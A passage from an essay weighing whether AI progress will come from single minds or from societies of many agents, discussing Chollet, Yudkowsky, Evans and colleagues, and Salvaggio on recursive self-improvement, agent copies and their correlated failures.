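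Reed doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible, and he says the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years. He expects a slower and more public process, in which hospitals, factories and armies with useful data have real bargaining power. That is much closer to Chollet's picture of civilization gradually improving its AIs than to Yudkowsky's seed AI, but it gives no reason to expect linear progress.

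### Many minds instead of one

In a 2026 essay in *Science*, Evans and colleagues defend a different part of the civilization claim. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of combining minds, not from better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language later let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy, so that the system was in a sense more intelligent than the scribe.

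They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could split itself into copies, give each a different part, and merge the results. If a copy got stuck, it could set up a smaller group of its own. They compare this growth to a city's and expect people to keep taking part in it.

Evolutionary history only weakly supports the claim that individual brains don't matter, because human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and large groups and language probably both required brains that big. Evans and colleagues have better evidence from reasoning models, which solve hard problems more accurately when researchers strengthen the debate-like exchanges in their reasoning. But if a single model can contain something like a society, "a society, not a single mind" no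 longer describes a limit on what one AI system can do.

Yudkowsky had made nearly this point in 2017. Chollet wrote that believers in an intelligence explosion equate intelligence with the abilities of "individual" agents, and Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's response that he didn't see why the word mattered. He cared little whether a computer system contained a hundred agents or one, as long as it seemed from the outside to pursue its goals coherently. On this view, Chollet was right that one mind can't replace civilization, but a company could run a civilization's worth of minds in its data centers.

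It is hard to say whether the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were one AI or many, and the proof is equally correct either way. They outnumbered most university faculties, but one company ran all of them and they shared a single goal. Chollet's question of whether *an* AI could build a better AI has the same difficulty.

A group of copies may still be a poor substitute for a society of different people. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that AI agents are usually many instances of the same trained model. He compares a closed group of them to a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, which amplifies its own output until nothing else is left. If 100 researchers each have a 2% chance of finding the right approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87% if they are independent, but only 2% if they all think exactly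 alike.

Salvaggio also describes an experiment from the summer of 2026, in which researchers gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents were good at setting up the engineering, but they didn't recognize when an approach had failed and they should start over. The experiment is decent evidence about that summer's agents, but it predates the models that produced the autumn's results. Copies of a model also don't all think exactly alike. Their outputs vary randomly, their makers can give them different instructions and information, and a company could mix several models.

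Groups of AI agents are easier to experiment on than human institutions. Evans and colleagues note that social scientists have spent a century studying how a team's size, hierarchy and division of labor affect its results, but that hardly anyone has applied this research to AI. People can't easily rerun a research institute with a different structure to see whether it would have done better, but a company could give the same hard problem to a thousand differently organized groups of agents, keep the arrangement that worked best, and repeat the experiment the next week. Where a computer can check the answers, a society of agents could therefore improve its own organization much faster than human institutions have.
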